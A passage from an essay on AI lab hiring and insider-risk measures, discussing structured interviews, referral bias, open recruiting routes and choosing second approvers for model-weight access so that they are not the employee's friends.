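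Those figures measure job performance, so they do not show that structured interviews detect thieves. Structure alone will not widen the range of views either. If the scoring guide rewards agreement with the company's strategy, interviewers will reject dissenters more consistently. But a lab writing the guide must at least decide whether to mark people down for particular beliefs. It could instead give candidates credit for describing a disagreement with an employer and how they handled it.

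A lab would lose little by keeping referrers out of the assessment. It could still collect the referrer's written account of the candidate and show it to interviewers only after they had recorded their scores. But the benefit may be small. At the technology company that Burks and colleagues studied, friendship with interviewers could not explain referred applicants' higher scores.

Besides referrals, labs can hire through open applications, advertised fellowships and recruiting at universities where they have few contacts. In the hypothetical lab described earlier, interview bias mattered much more than open applications did, so a lab that added new routes but kept a biased interview might see little change. Applicants from outside the lab's network would also have no colleague there to vouch for their reliability. Vetting suited to their level of access and a period of supervised work could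 provide some of the missing evidence.

Choosing approvers carefully could reduce insider risk without affecting whom the lab hires. RAND recommends at level 4 that no one be able to access the most sensitive insights alone, and Anthropic has described plans to require more than one person's approval for access to model weights. This safeguard is weaker if the employee and the approver are friends, because if one is harmful, the other is more likely to be harmful too. If an employee needs approval from one of ten qualified colleagues and is close friends with two of them, a random choice will pick a friend 20 per cent of the time. Excluding those two still leaves eight people to choose from.

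In a small team where everyone is linked, the second approver would have to come from outside the team. A manager could also misuse the lab's records of these links to identify a critic's friends and allies. To reduce this risk, the lab could load the links into the software that assigns approvers without letting managers see them.
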